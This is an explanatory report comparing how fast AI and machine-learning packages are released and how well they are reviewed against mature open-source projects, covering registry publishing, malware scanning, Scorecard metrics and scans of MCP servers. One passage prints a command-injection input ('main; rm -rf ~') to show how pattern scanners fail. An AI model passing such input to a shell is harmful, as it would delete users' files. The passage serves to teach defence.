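# Release speed and security review in AI and machine-learning software packages, compared with mature open source

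## How AI packages are built, published and checked

A software package is a bundle of reusable code that its author publishes under a name and version number so that other people can install it. Programmers download packages from a registry, a public service that stores and distributes them. The most important registries for artificial intelligence are the Python Package Index (PyPI), for Python, and npm, for JavaScript. A program that trains a model, or just sends questions to a company's chatbot, often needs dozens of packages. These are called its dependencies, and many have dependencies of their own.

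Many AI packages are only a few years old, and small teams release new versions of them often. Critics claim that these packages get less security review than long-established open-source software, and that this leads to flaws, neglected maintenance and hijacked releases (malicious versions of a genuine package, published by someone with stolen access). These are separate claims, and the evidence can be good for one and poor for another. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how a package is built and published, and who, if anyone, checks it along the way.

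### From an edit to a stranger's computer

GitHub hosts much of the world's open-source development. A developer who fixes a bug in a package there submits the edit as a pull request, a proposed change that shows the old and new lines side by side. A maintainer, someone with the right to change the project's official code, can read it, ask for corrections and merge it into that code. By default, GitHub does not require a second person to review the change. A project can set GitHub to block any merge that lacks another person's approval, but a maintainer who works alone has no one to give it.

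People who install from a registry get merged code only after someone makes a release, a snapshot of the project with its own version number. A release pipeline, which is a series of automated steps, usually builds the files and uploads them. The registry must verify that the pipeline is allowed to publish under the project's name. The older method uses an API token, a secret string that works like a password. PyPI's ordinary tokens stay valid until someone revokes them, so a thief can use one long after stealing it.

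Trusted Publishing replaces the stored secret with a short-lived token. *Trusted publishing* (2023), an introduction to the method by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes the steps. The service that runs the pipeline, such as GitHub, issues it a signed identity token naming the repository and the workflow file. The pipeline sends this token to PyPI, which compares it with the workflows that the project's owners have registered. If one matches, PyPI sends back an API token that works only for that project and expires after 15 minutes, and the pipeline uses it to upload its files.

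All this establishes where a file came from, but not that the code is safe or its authors trustworthy, as PyPI's *Security model and considerations* acknowledges. It also warns that anyone with unrestricted commit access to a repository can, by default, change the publishing workflow. Weak control over code changes therefore weakens control over releases, whatever kind of token a project uses.

When a user runs an install command, the installer fetches the package, the packages it requires, the packages those require, and so on. A package that is installed only because another package needs it is a transitive dependency, and most users never learn its name. Installing a package can also run code automatically. npm packages may include scripts that run on installation, although npm has skipped them by default since version 12 in July 2026, as *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually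 Use in 2026* (Trent, 2026) explains.

The version that gets installed depends on how the requirement is written. `foo>=1.3` accepts version 1.3 and everything later, so the same requirement can install different code from one day to the next. Pinning, written `foo==1.3`, fixes the version but did not always fix the files, because one Python release can consist of several files and PyPI used to accept new files for a release of any age. An attacker with stolen publishing access could have added a malicious file to a version that users had pinned years before. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) announced a fix for older releases, and the registry's staff knew of nobody who had exploited the gap. A lock file gives stronger protection because it also records a checksum of each file, a value that changes if the contents change. The common command `pip freeze` lists only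 names and versions, so its output is not a lock file, as PyPI's *Incident Report* on two attacks in 2026 points out.

### The same door for everyone

The Python Packaging User Guide's *Glossary* describes PyPI as open to all Python developers, and npm describes its registry as a free service for anyone who wants to publish an open-source package. Neither registry has a person read each new package before it is published, and the volume alone would make that hard. PyPI (2025) counted more than 130,000 new projects that year, and by spring 2026 its staff reported 700 to 800 a day, about twice the 2025 average. GitHub, which owns the npm registry, reported that more than 30,000 packages were published there each day.

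npm does now put a machine in the doorway. Under the rules in GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026), a scanner examines every new package before anyone can install it, typically within about five minutes, and the package then goes live, waits for manual review or stays out. So people at npm may see some packages in advance, but only those that the scanner picks out. PyPI mostly works the other way round: it publishes first and acts on reports afterwards.

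Neither registry has a separate upload process for AI packages, so a library that holds the keys to a company's AI accounts goes through the same process as one that formats dates. If AI packages get less scrutiny, the difference must arise within the projects before release or among the people who look at the code afterwards.

### Five kinds of scrutiny

Scrutiny here means that someone other than the author checks the code, at any stage from proposed change to installation. People often use the word "review" for several kinds of scrutiny that catch different problems.

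The first check is a review of changes to the code. The reviewer sees a few altered lines with an explanation, which is about the best chance anyone gets to notice a subtle mistake. Review does not protect against an attacker who uploads directly to the registry with a stolen token, because that code never passes through the repository.

Requiring approval for releases addresses that gap. In May 2026 npm made an optional staging queue generally available, as GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) announced. The pipeline uploads a finished package to the queue, and a maintainer must then release it using two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity on top of the password. In July 2026 PyPI was still waiting for a technical standard for its equivalent, though its users can make a GitHub pipeline pause until a named reviewer approves.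 Approval need not involve much reading, since *Staged publishing* says a maintainer can approve up to 100 packages with a single authentication. If the approver also wrote the code, the step helps stop intruders from publishing but doesn't add a second reader.

Registries scan packages for malicious code, so they will normally miss an honest programming error that lets attackers in. GitHub reported in April 2026 that hundreds of newly published npm packages contained malicious code every day, and that a person confirmed each detection before the company acted. The scanner now runs before publication, and it is unclear how well it performs there. In OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?*, a researcher who tracks malicious packages complains that npm has published neither a catch rate nor a false-alarm rate, and predicts that the scanner will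 miss packages whose first version is clean and whose payload arrives weeks later. The researcher also doubts that a person can confirm detections within five minutes, but this objection is weaker because GitHub's announcement says suspicious packages can be held longer for manual review.

On PyPI, outside researchers do much of the scanning and report what they find. Administrators can then quarantine a project, which blocks installation but lets them restore the project if the report was wrong. They had quarantined roughly 140 projects by the end of 2024 and cleared one of them, according to PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024). PyPI now quarantines a project automatically when it receives enough reports from trusted researchers. In 2025 it processed more than 2,000 malware reports, 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day. PyPI had only one full-time security employee in 2024.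 The Python Software Foundation's *Announcing new Security Developer at the PSF* (2026) introduced a developer who would join the foundation's two existing security specialists. By then, the amount of malware published on and removed from PyPI had risen 60% in a year.

An outside audit is much deeper and much rarer. Trail of Bits' *Our audit of PyPI* covers two programs behind the registry: Warehouse, which runs the site, and cabotage, which deploys it. The auditors found flaws in both, none critical. Warehouse had automated tests covering every branch of its code, while cabotage had one active maintainer, an incomplete test suite and no system to run tests automatically. The auditors also concluded that reading code manually remains invaluable for finding flaws that arise where parts of a system meet, which automated tools tend to miss. However, an audit covers only the code as it stood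 at the time, and a project that releases weekly soon contains code that wasn't audited.

Users can make the final checks. Few people read the code of the packages they install, but they can compare their list of packages against published advisories. An advisory is a public record of a security flaw that lists the affected and fixed versions, often under a CVE number such as CVE-2025-3248 (the year followed by a serial number). OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, uses the same machine-readable format to record malicious packages, so a count of records can mix accidental flaws with attacks if it does not separate them. Users can also check provenance, the verifiable record of where a file came from, which PyPI (2026) now displays on a security tab for each project. A release without provenance is not necessarily malicious, but users cannot verify its origin cryptographically.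 Users can also set a cooldown, which tells an installer to ignore versions published in the last few days. This only helps if somebody else examines the new version in the meantime. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for automatic updates, now applies a three-day cooldown by default, according to SC Media's *GitHub and PyPI implement new security measures against supply-chain attacks* (2026).

A package can have one of these safeguards and lack the rest. A one-person project on npm can pass the scan, go through staged approval and have valid provenance even if only its author has read the code. A project whose members debate every change can still publish with an old token stored on someone's laptop.

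### The layers of the AI stack

"AI package" covers software with very little in common. Seven layers of this software come up repeatedly below, and a flaw or a hijacked release harms the user differently in each.

| Layer | Example | What it does | What an attacker could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical framework | PyTorch | Does the arithmetic of training and running neural networks | Training machines, data and models |
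| Inference server | vLLM | Runs a trained model and answers requests to it | The server and its users' prompts |
| AI gateway | LiteLLM | Routes requests to many AI providers | The keys to all those providers |
| Agent framework | Microsoft's agent-framework | Helps build programs in which a language model chooses and runs actions | Whatever the agent may touch |
| Thin wrapper | llm-anthropic | Passes prompts from a command-line tool to Anthropic's models | A provider key and the user's machine |
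| MCP server | mcp-server-fetch | Fetches web pages for AI applications | The network around the server |
| Niche research library | TransformerLens | Lets researchers inspect the inside of a language model | A researcher's computer |

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to offer tools and data to AI applications. Attackers can compromise even official packages from well-known owners. Markovic (2026), in *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework*, reported that attackers compromised two releases of Microsoft's framework in November 2026.

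The layers also differ greatly in how many packages depend on them. In *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain*, Hu, Nie and colleagues (2025) searched PyPI and npm for packages related to language models, used a language model and manual checks to narrow 54,393 results to 13,486, and mapped the dependencies among them. About a quarter had no link to any other package in the set. Of the 2,571 groups of connected packages, which they call dependency trees, about 72% had fewer than five packages, while the largest had 5,205. More than 1,300 packages depended, directly or through others, on transformers, a library that loads and runs models.

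The map leaves out general-purpose packages, so a real installation pulls in more packages than the map shows. The map's structure matters more than its totals, because carefully reviewing a few central libraries protects many downstream users, while almost nobody has a reason to read the thousands of packages at the edge. Most AI packages are at that edge, so an average across all of them mostly describes packages that few people review.

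### What a thin wrapper adds and what it brings

Much of that edge consists of small packages around somebody else's service. Imagine one called `shortform`, which summarises text. Its entire code might be this:

```python
import os
from openai import OpenAI

client = OpenAI(api_key=os.environ["OPENAI_API_KEY"])

def summarise(text, model, words=100):
    reply = client.responses.create(
        model=model,
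        input=f"Summarise this in {words} words:\n\n{text}",
    )
    return reply.output_text
```

The package adds one function, which a competent programmer could write in a few minutes. The model, the servers and the hard engineering are OpenAI's. A reviewer could read all of the package's code in one short sitting and would probably find nothing wrong with it.

The wrapper brings more with it, starting with access to the user's OpenAI key. The fourth line reads the key from the environment, a set of values that the operating system gives to a running program. Any other code in the same process can read the same values, so if the user also keeps a cloud password there, the wrapper can read that too, even though it doesn't need it.

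`shortform` requires OpenAI's client library, which requires packages for network connections and for checking data, which have dependencies of their own. The user would need most of these anyway to call OpenAI directly. But if the author also adds a package for coloured terminal output and another for retrying failed requests, the user installs those two and their dependencies only because of the wrapper, and all of that code runs with the same access to the key.

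The wrapper also adds its author to the people a user must trust, who already include OpenAI and the maintainers of its library's dependencies. The user relies on `shortform`'s author to protect a PyPI account, notice when a dependency publishes a security fix, and hand the project over sensibly if they lose interest. The user cannot judge any of this from the few lines of code they read, and a requirement of `shortform>=0.3` extends the trust to versions the author has not yet written.

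Even a thorough code scan of the wrapper measures only a small part of the risk, so a wrapper with fewer flaws per line than Django can still carry more risk than its benefits justify.

### What counts as mature

This report compares AI packages with mature open source, meaning projects with a long public history, wide use, and known rules for who decides and who takes over when someone leaves. NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical arrays, dates from the mid-2000s and has a steering council. Django, a framework for building websites, appeared in 2005, and a non-profit foundation supports it. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, dates from 1991, and its maintainers pass changes up a hierarchy to Linus Torvalds.

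The definition of "mature" deliberately leaves out review quality so that it can be measured separately. If "mature" meant "well reviewed", any poorly reviewed package would by definition get less review than mature software, and no record of who read which code could disprove the claim that AI packages do. Under the definition used here, a long-established project might turn out to review its code badly.

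The AI and mature categories overlap. PyTorch is about ten years old, has an enormous user base and has belonged to a foundation since 2022, so it resembles NumPy more than it resembles `shortform`. The three mature examples also reach users by different routes. NumPy and Django are distributed through PyPI, but most people get the kernel from a Linux distribution, whose staff or volunteers select, build and test software before passing it on, so the kernel is a good comparison for the review of changes but a poor one for hijacked releases.

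### The claim in five parts

Split up, the claim says that AI packages, compared with mature open source:

1. change faster, which releases and merged changes per month can show;
2. get less review, measured by the share of changes that someone other than the author examined before the merge;
3. contain more flaws, for which the same scanner or auditor has to look at both groups and allow for their size;
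4. receive fixes later, counted in days from the report of a flaw to a corrected version;
5. suffer hijacked releases more often, as a rate per package and year.

Counterfeit packages are new malicious packages whose names imitate something genuine. They do not belong in the fifth count because better review inside the genuine project would not have stopped them.

None of the five claims implies another. For example, a project can release every day and still have a second person read every change. Even if all five were true, the critics' claim that fast releases and thin review caused the flaws and hijackings would still need evidence. That evidence could come from comparing AI packages with each other, to see whether those with less review have more flaws and hijackings.

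Project age is the most obvious factor other than AI that could produce the same pattern. New projects tend to change fast, because their developers are still working out what the software should do, and they tend to have few maintainers. A comparison between a two-year-old agent framework and Django, which is about twenty years old, would mostly reflect this difference in age. It would be better to compare the agent framework with a two-year-old web framework.

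A widely used package attracts more people who might review it and more people who search it for flaws, so its list of advisories grows even if its code is better than average. Bounties also encourage people to search, so a package in a field without them can have no recorded flaws even if it is just as flawed. Of the 180 flaws that Hu and colleagues gathered, 148 came from huntr, a site that pays bounties for flaws in AI software. This somewhat overstates huntr's share, because the researchers kept huntr's version when several sources listed the same flaw.

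Attackers choose targets for what they can steal. An AI gateway holds keys to many paid services, so it attracts them however well its maintainers review their code. Tools that manage cloud passwords are attractive for the same reason, though they have nothing to do with AI. The attackers who compromised LiteLLM in March 2026 also hit telnyx, a package for a telephone and messaging service. If gateways are hijacked more often than NumPy, the keys they hold may explain the difference better than code review does. To separate the two effects, researchers could compare a gateway with a non-AI package of similar age and popularity that also handles credentials.

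## What project records show about speed and review

Release speed is easy to measure because PyPI lists the upload date of every version of a package. There is no similar record of who read each change before it was merged, so researchers have to infer review from evidence such as approvals, comments and repository settings. As a result, there is good evidence that AI packages change faster than other software, but much weaker evidence that they get less review.

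### How young the projects are

GitHub's yearly report on site activity, *Octoverse* (2025), counted more than 1.1 million public repositories that used an LLM software kit, a library for sending requests to large language models. Developers had created 693,867 of these in the previous twelve months, so about six in ten were less than a year old.

Most of these repositories are not packages that other software depends on. A student's weekend chatbot and LangChain, a popular agent framework, each count as one repository. The figure is good evidence that a great many people have started building with language models, but weak evidence of how old the libraries they use are.

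*Open Source LLM Development Landscape 2.0* (2025), by the open-source team of the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, covers 114 prominent projects related to language models. Their median age was 30 months, and 62% began after October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out. The team picked the projects from a global ranking of GitHub projects by OpenRank, a measure of influence based on how developers work together, and kept those with a score of 50 or more.

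This method favours projects that were busy in the summer of 2025, so it could easily leave out a widely used library that rarely needs changes. The list also includes some older general-purpose software, such as Apache Airflow, which schedules data-processing jobs. Still, the median age of two and a half years is far below Django's two decades, and no reasonable change to the selection would close that gap.

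The turnover between editions was also high. Ant Open Source's *Open Source LLM Development 2025* (2025), published in June 2025, listed 135 projects, which the team found by starting with famous ones such as PyTorch and vLLM and following their developers to related projects. The second edition, a little over three months later, dropped 60 of the 135. Most had missed its higher bar for inclusion, so the 60 were not all abandoned. But Ant Open Source named some projects that seemed to have ended, including Text Generation Inference, an inference server that Hugging Face gradually gave up as the program fell behind vLLM and SGLang in performance. Servers that still run such a program will probably get few security fixes for it.

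The June edition compared the whole field to a hackathon, a short contest in which teams build software quickly. Ant Open Source also cited a directory of 5,079 AI tools, of which 1,232, nearly a quarter, had been archived or abandoned. The directory covers tools of every kind, and it's hard to know whether a quarter is a lot without a matching count for other software.

### How often they release

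The most useful comparison of speed is in *So where are all the AI apps?* (Gallagher and Dimmendaal, 2026), a study of whether AI tools had made programmers more productive. The researchers took the 15,000 most downloaded packages on PyPI in December 2025, grouped them by the year of their first release, and counted the final versions that each published in successive twelve-month periods. They used a language model to sort the packages into AI and non-AI, and its labels matched theirs on 93 of 100 packages.

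AI packages that first appeared in 2023 had a median of 20 releases in their first twelve months, almost twice the median for other packages that first appeared that year. Both groups were the same age, so newness cannot explain the difference.

Gallagher and Dimmendaal then checked whether popularity explained the difference by splitting the 15,000 packages into a more downloaded half and a less downloaded half. In the more downloaded half, AI packages released after ChatGPT had a median of 21 to 26 releases a year, while other packages stayed at about 10. The gap was smaller in the less downloaded half, so release speed differed most among the packages that matter most to other people's security.

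The size of the gap depends heavily on the counting method. Nine days before the revised analysis, Gallagher and Dimmendaal posted an earlier version with a median of about 55 releases a year for new AI packages in 2023. It covered only the 1,500 most downloaded packages and scaled a package's first partial year up to a full one, so a package that appeared in December and released five versions that month would count as having 60 a year. They saw similar patterns when they excluded packages with only a month or two of activity, but the revised figures are much more believable. Both versions leave out packages that people had stopped downloading by the end of 2025.

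The release rate of LiteLLM, an AI gateway, depends on what counts as a release. Version 1.82.7 appeared on 24 March 2026 and 1.108.0 on 4 November. The minor number, the second of the three parts in a version number, rose by 26 in those 225 days, or once every 8.7 days on average. But *litellm 1.110.4* (2026), the release history from LiteLLM's developer, BerriAI, lists version 1.107.0 only as a series of release candidates, which are trial versions. Since at least one minor number had no full release, the average interval between full minor releases was nine days or more.

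On 28 April, LiteLLM announced a new numbering scheme in which the minor number would mark weekly releases and the patch number urgent fixes. The developers kept to the weekly schedule in November, when they released 1.108.0, 1.109.0 and 1.110.0 exactly seven days apart.

Depending on which versions are counted, LiteLLM had anywhere from three to at least 51 releases between 4 and 25 November. The developers were maintaining several minor versions side by side, and BerriAI published at least 33 final versions in that period, about one every 16 hours. Adding its 18 development builds and release candidates brings the total to at least 51.

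vLLM, the inference server, moves more slowly. vLLM (2026) published version 0.16.0 on 25 February and vLLM published 0.22.0 on 29 May, which makes six minor numbers in 93 days. Django's developers, by contrast, normally bring out a feature version about every eight months and publish small corrections in between.

| Software | What counts as a release | Period | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
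| LiteLLM | Any final version | 4–25 November 2026 | About 16 hours |
| LiteLLM | New minor version | 4–18 November 2026 | 7 days |
| vLLM | New minor version | 25 February–29 May 2026 | 15.5 days, if no number was skipped |
| Popular AI packages | Any final version, median package | Packages born after ChatGPT | 14 to 17 days |
| Popular non-AI packages | Any final version, median package | Steady over the years | About 37 days |
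| Django | Feature version | Usual schedule | About 8 months |

The two rows of medians are the fairest comparison because they use one rule for both groups. The LiteLLM rows describe an extreme case, and automated trackers can make it look more extreme by counting nightly and development builds. releasealert.dev's *BerriAI/litellm* includes these builds and lists about 1,420 releases, one every 17 hours. Raw counts have this problem generally, because more than one in eight versions on PyPI carries a pre-release tag, according to *PyPI stats 2026* (2026) from piwheels, which builds Python packages for the Raspberry Pi.

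Gallagher and Dimmendaal suggest that AI packages may be released so quickly because people who build AI tools are better at using them, or because investors' money pays for more work on the packages. They cannot separate the two effects with their data, but they note that skill alone should have sped up unpopular AI packages as much as popular ones. The money explanation matters for security because a company that can pay for more programming can also pay for more review, though it may not.

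### Breaking changes

A breaking change makes a user's existing code or configuration stop working. Under semantic versioning, a widely used convention, developers reserve breaking changes for new major versions, so an upgrade from 1.9 to 2.0 may break a user's code but one from 1.9 to 1.10 should not. Packages whose major version is still 0, such as vLLM, come with no promise of stability. This is not specific to AI, since piwheels found that 52.3% of all versions on PyPI had a major version of 0.

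LiteLLM is past version 1, but its developers don't follow the convention strictly. The notes for *v1.99.0*, a minor release, have a section headed "Breaking Changes". One of those changes turned on audit logging for paying customers who had never set the option. In *v1.100.0*, the developers deleted a setting and changed how often the software retries failed requests to one provider.

Patch releases can also require work from users. LiteLLM's long-term-support line is for customers who want as little change as possible. According to LiteLLM's *Changelog*, version 1.108.15 on that line began refusing requests in some deployments whose configuration lacked an explicit provider key, and users had to add one before upgrading. pepy.tech's *litellm* (2026) shows that the line had reached 1.108.26 by 5 December, which is 26 patch numbers in 31 days.

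In *How Python Audio Libraries Change Across Releases*, Modrzejewski, Rokita and Neumann (2026) compared release notes with code to see how well developers of machine-learning software for speech and music warn their users. They selected 56 repositories and traced the structure of 49 packages through 1,395 releases. A module is a file or folder of code that users can import by name. The outermost layer of modules stayed the same in 86.1% of the steps from one release to the next, but the full set of module files stayed the same in only 61.4%.

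The release notes named only an estimated 8.9% of removed modules, and the estimate fell to 4.3% after the researchers checked the matches by hand. In one release of Coqui TTS, a speech synthesiser, the developers moved several modules without keeping the old import paths, and none of the eight entries in the notes mentioned the move.

Many of these modules were probably internal parts that no user ever imported, so the figure overstates the effect on users. Modrzejewski and colleagues also cite an earlier study of 45 Python packages in which 114 of 405 breaking changes were missing from the changelogs. The two studies count different things, so their percentages can't be compared, but developers outside AI evidently also fail to announce some breaking changes. The audio study's comparison group was 13 other machine-learning libraries, so that comparison doesn't show how AI packages differ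 from mature software.

Some AI developers have since promised more stability. LangChain, which had a reputation for breaking its users' code, reached version 1.0 in October 2025, and its developers promised no breaking changes before 2.0. This has some security value, because people who expect an upgrade to break something put it off and miss security fixes while they wait. In the three months to early December 2026, LiteLLM's second most downloaded version was 1.83.10, with 8.9 million downloads according to pepy.tech, although the latest release was more than 25 minor version numbers ahead. That figure includes downloads by automated test systems, so it is not a count of people using old code.

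### What Scorecard can and cannot measure

OpenSSF Scorecard is the usual tool for comparing security practices across many projects. It runs 18 checks on a repository, scores each from 0 to 10, and combines the scores in a weighted average.

The code-review check samples recent changes and looks for approval by someone other than the author. It also counts a merge by a different person as implied review, which is generous because someone can merge a change without reading it. The branch-protection check covers the rules for a project's main line of code. A project earns points if it prevents developers from overwriting the history, and more if it requires approvals and passing tests before a merge.

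The maintenance check is mostly arithmetic. Tsakpinis, Ergüleç and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard*, give the formula for a project that is at least 90 days old and that its owners have not archived:

$$\text{score} = \min\left(10,\ 10 \times \frac{\text{commits} + \text{issue activity}}{90/7}\right)$$

Commits are saved changes to the code, and issue activity means bug reports and comments by the project's own members. Both are counted over the past 90 days. The divisor is the number of weeks in that period, about 12.9, so thirteen commits earn the full 10 points and six earn 5 after rounding.

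Scorecard's overall score is awkward to use as a test of the critics' claim because it partly rewards the speed they worry about. A project with hundreds of commits a month gets a 10 for maintenance even if nobody reads them, while a small finished library that needs two corrections a quarter gets a 2. Researchers who want to measure review should use the code-review check on its own.

Scorecard also misses whatever happens outside the repository. Linux kernel developers review patches by email, for example, and a company may review code on a private server before publishing it. Scorecard records −1 ("unknown") when it can't evaluate a check, and 0 when the project fails the check.

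GitHub found in 2025 that 47 of the 50 top open-source projects either ran Scorecard or had an outside party scan them, but it did not report their scores, so the count is not evidence that they passed.

### Scores for research software

In *Operationalizing Research Software for Supply Chain Security*, Kalu, Thiruvathukal and colleagues (2026) ran Scorecard on 5,937 research software projects and 2,575 repositories of the Apache Software Foundation, a long-established organisation that looks after several hundred open-source projects. The median score was 2.9 for research software and 3.9 for Apache. Scorecard failed to evaluate a slightly larger share of checks for Apache, so missing data doesn't explain the gap.

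The Apache repositories' one-point advantage is real but modest, and 3.9 out of 10 is not an impressive score for the group that represents good governance in this comparison. The groups also overlap, since a quarter of the Apache repositories scored 3.3 or less and a quarter of the research projects scored 3.6 or more.

Scores varied considerably with who maintained the software. Research projects run by individuals had a median score of 2.7, those run by research groups 3.1, and those run by a community or foundation 3.6, which is close to Apache's score. Projects run by companies scored 3.0. If the same pattern holds for AI packages, a well-governed AI project should score about as well as any other well-governed project, but commercial backing alone won't be enough to reach that level.

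Research software only partly represents AI packages, however. Kalu and colleagues drew their sample from a catalogue of software for every branch of science, so a program for analysing telescope images counts as much as one for training neural networks. A niche research library like TransformerLens fits the sample well, but LiteLLM and vLLM don't because they have many commercial users. The study also reports overall scores, and the researchers could only suggest that less frequent code review and weaker branch protection explained the difference.

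An earlier study by Zahan and colleagues, which Tsakpinis and colleagues cite, found that 75.9% of PyPI packages scored 0 on the maintenance check. Some of these packages are surely neglected, but a small library that works may need no changes for years. The figure also covers PyPI as a whole, so it is not evidence that AI packages are worse. Central packages are much more active than the rest. When Tsakpinis and colleagues examined 4,010 repositories linked to the most central 1% of PyPI libraries, more than 3,000 had commits in each year from 2021 to 2023.

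Even established machine-learning libraries can go dormant. Modrzejewski and colleagues studied only audio repositories with a substantial history, normally at least 300 commits and 15 authors. Of the 56 that qualified, 15 were dormant, which usually meant no commit in the past year. Another 32 had dropped below a quarter of their peak activity, though some of these, such as librosa, were still under steady development. The other nine were near enough to their peak to count as active. Four of the 12 packages built around a single published model were dormant, perhaps because their developers had moved on to the next model.

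An AI package may therefore get a new release every two weeks while it is popular and none a few years later. Critics who complain about hasty releases and those who complain about neglect may be describing the same packages at different ages.

### The flood of AI-written code

AI also changes how much code needs review, in mature projects as well as new ones. Gallagher and Dimmendaal noted in an update that people created more than 25,000 new packages on PyPI in March 2026, nearly twice as many as in March 2025. They had found no sign of such a jump in their original analysis, which was only a few weeks old.

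The developer of hexora, a program that looks for malicious Python code, noticed the same trend. *PyPI packages are increasing rapidly* (2026), the developer's account, reports that the number of versions published each week had risen 30% since 2025. It attributes the whole increase to AI, which upload counts alone can't prove. A few runaway publishers contribute a lot of versions, and one package, esdd-client, had 392 new versions in a single day.

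The same account has better evidence about the work this causes. Many of the new packages were clearly machine-written, and they often ran text as code unnecessarily. Malware authors use the same trick to hide what their programs do, so hexora raised false alarms that a person then had to examine. One harmless package stored its own code, disguised, in a database and ran it from there. Many of the packages that triggered false alarms were agent frameworks and similar AI tools. Careless AI packages therefore take up the time of the few people who look for malicious ones, which leaves everyone who installs from PyPI slightly less protected.

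Growth on GitHub has been faster still. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026) reported record numbers of commits and pushes "as developers build with agents". Developers merged 1.3 billion pull requests in the year to September, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), compared with 518.7 million in the previous year's report. AI agents wrote the first draft of 17% of new pull requests in March and more than 40% in September. Constantin's *GitHub Universe* (2026) also put the agents' share at 40%.

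Far fewer AI-written changes are visible in the packages that other software relies on most. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) counts the commits made to 3,533 active repositories over a year that had a recorded sign of AI, such as a line crediting an assistant. In PyPI packages, 2.57% of commits had one. More than four in five repositories had no such commits, and ten repositories accounted for 40.8% of all such commits.

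The gap between 40% and 2.57% has several causes. The 40% figure covers all new pull requests on GitHub in one month, many of them to private or experimental projects, while the 2.57% figure covers accepted changes to important packages over a year. Developers don't have to disclose that they used AI, so 2.57% is a minimum and probably well below the true share. The maintainers of important packages may also be rejecting much of what agents send them, but these records don't show whether they are.

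GitHub's counts show that new pull requests rose by 20.4% in 2025 and new issues by about 11%, while the number of comments on them barely changed. That works out at about 15% fewer comments per issue or pull request. This is at best suggestive evidence of less review, because a careful reviewer may approve a change without comment, and GitHub itself warns against inferring causes from these numbers. In a later analysis, which Briefly's *GitHub's Points to a More Global, AI-Challenged Open Source Ecosystem in 2026* summarises, GitHub states more directly that maintainers face a flood of inaccurate, low-quality AI contributions that take up reviewers' time and do little for the project.

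AI can also review code. In GitHub's interviews, 72.6% of the developers who used its Copilot review tool said it made them more effective. But GitHub sells Copilot, and developers who found the tool useless would mostly have stopped using it before the interviews. Scorecard doesn't count reviews by bots, so a project that relies on them will look unreviewed.

### From fast to unreviewed

Frequent releases don't prove that code is going unchecked, because release frequency measures how often developers publish, regardless of how much they changed. If a team merges 100 changes a month, its reviewers have the same amount to read whether it publishes them in one release or in 20.

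Many of LiteLLM's releases are small. The changelog summary for version 1.111.1 has one item, a correction to how the software records failed requests, and the same fix went into 1.108.21. The developers maintain several release lines at once, so a single change can produce four or five releases. The 33 final versions in November therefore contained far fewer than 33 separate batches of new code.

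Frequent releases also bring fixes to users sooner. On 20 November, versions 1.106.12, 1.108.13 and 1.109.3 closed a security hole that let access keys belonging to no user look up other keys of the same kind, so customers on three release lines got the fix on the same day. These releases don't show how long the hole had been open, and the changelog gives no date for its discovery.

vLLM is a warning against taking this defence too far. Version 0.22.0 contained 459 commits from 230 contributors, 63 of them new to the project, as vLLM reported. If that is typical, and a minor version comes out every 15 or 16 days, the project takes in about 29 commits a day. A project can review that much code, but it needs a lot of reviewers. vLLM may have them, since it had more contributors in 2025 than any other open-source project on GitHub. Contributors also create work for reviewers, though, and a contributor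 count doesn't separate the two roles. There is some sign of care in the schedule: for version 0.16.0 the developers stopped taking new features on 8 February and published 17 days later.

Review can also harm security by delaying fixes. Only about one in three of the updates that Dependabot proposes as pull requests goes out in the same month. GitHub found that projects with automatic merging of these updates fixed known flaws more consistently than projects that waited for a person. Across GitHub as a whole, the average repair time for critical flaws fell from 37 days to 26 in the same year that activity on the site reached a record. But automatic merging also lets in a hijacked release of a dependency if nobody has caught it yet.

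Neither GitHub's totals nor the scores for research software show what share of merged changes a second person examined. Much of the data needed to measure this is public, because GitHub displays approvals on pull requests, and a researcher could start with the 15,000 packages that Gallagher and Dimmendaal have sorted. It is plausible that AI packages get less review when small teams are under pressure to ship, and LiteLLM's relaxed approval of its own releases is one example. Until someone counts the reviewed changes, though, the claim is unproven for AI packages in general.

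Even a good result would not cover the last step, when maintainers upload the finished files. The PyPI page for vLLM 0.29.0 shows that its maintainers uploaded the release without Trusted Publishing or provenance, so users cannot trace the files to the code that vLLM's more than 2,000 contributors wrote and reviewed.

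## What code scans find in wrappers, tool servers and small libraries

If AI packages get less review than mature software, more mistakes should survive in their published code, where researchers can search for them directly. The most thorough searches cover MCP servers, small programs that offer tools to AI applications through the Model Context Protocol. A tool is a function that a language model can call, for example to send an email or query a database. Public directories list thousands of MCP servers and usually link to their source code. Other thin wrappers are harder to study as a group because PyPI doesn't label them.

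MCP servers fit the critics' description of AI packages well. Nearly all of them are young, because Anthropic released the protocol in November 2024. They are also small. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a median of about 925 lines of code and two contributors in 583 servers collected in March 2025. In a project with two contributors, only one other contributor could review each change.

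### How a pattern-based scanner works

Many of these searches use a pattern-based scanner. This is a program with a list of text patterns that often accompany security flaws. It compares the patterns with the source code and reports every match. Two lines of Python show where this goes wrong:

```python
subprocess.run("git status", shell=True)
subprocess.run("git log " + branch, shell=True)
```

Both lines pass a command to the operating system. The top line always runs the same harmless command. The bottom line is open to command injection, because a caller who supplies `main; rm -rf ~` as the branch name can delete the user's files. A pattern for `shell=True` matches both lines. To tell them apart, a scanner has to trace where `branch` comes from, perhaps through several files, which simple pattern matching can't do.

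A scanner's precision, the share of its reports that are real problems, can be very low. AppSec Santa (2026), a website about application security tools, tested scanners on 33 MCP servers and got 27 pattern matches, of which six were genuine concerns. The scanners had flagged ordinary tool descriptions as threats. The problem is probably worse for agent skills, which are downloadable folders of instructions and scripts for an AI agent. Skills consist largely of instructions to a model, so a pattern that treats such instructions as suspicious will match many harmless skills. A scanner's count of "dangerous" skills therefore means little unless someone has checked a sample by hand.

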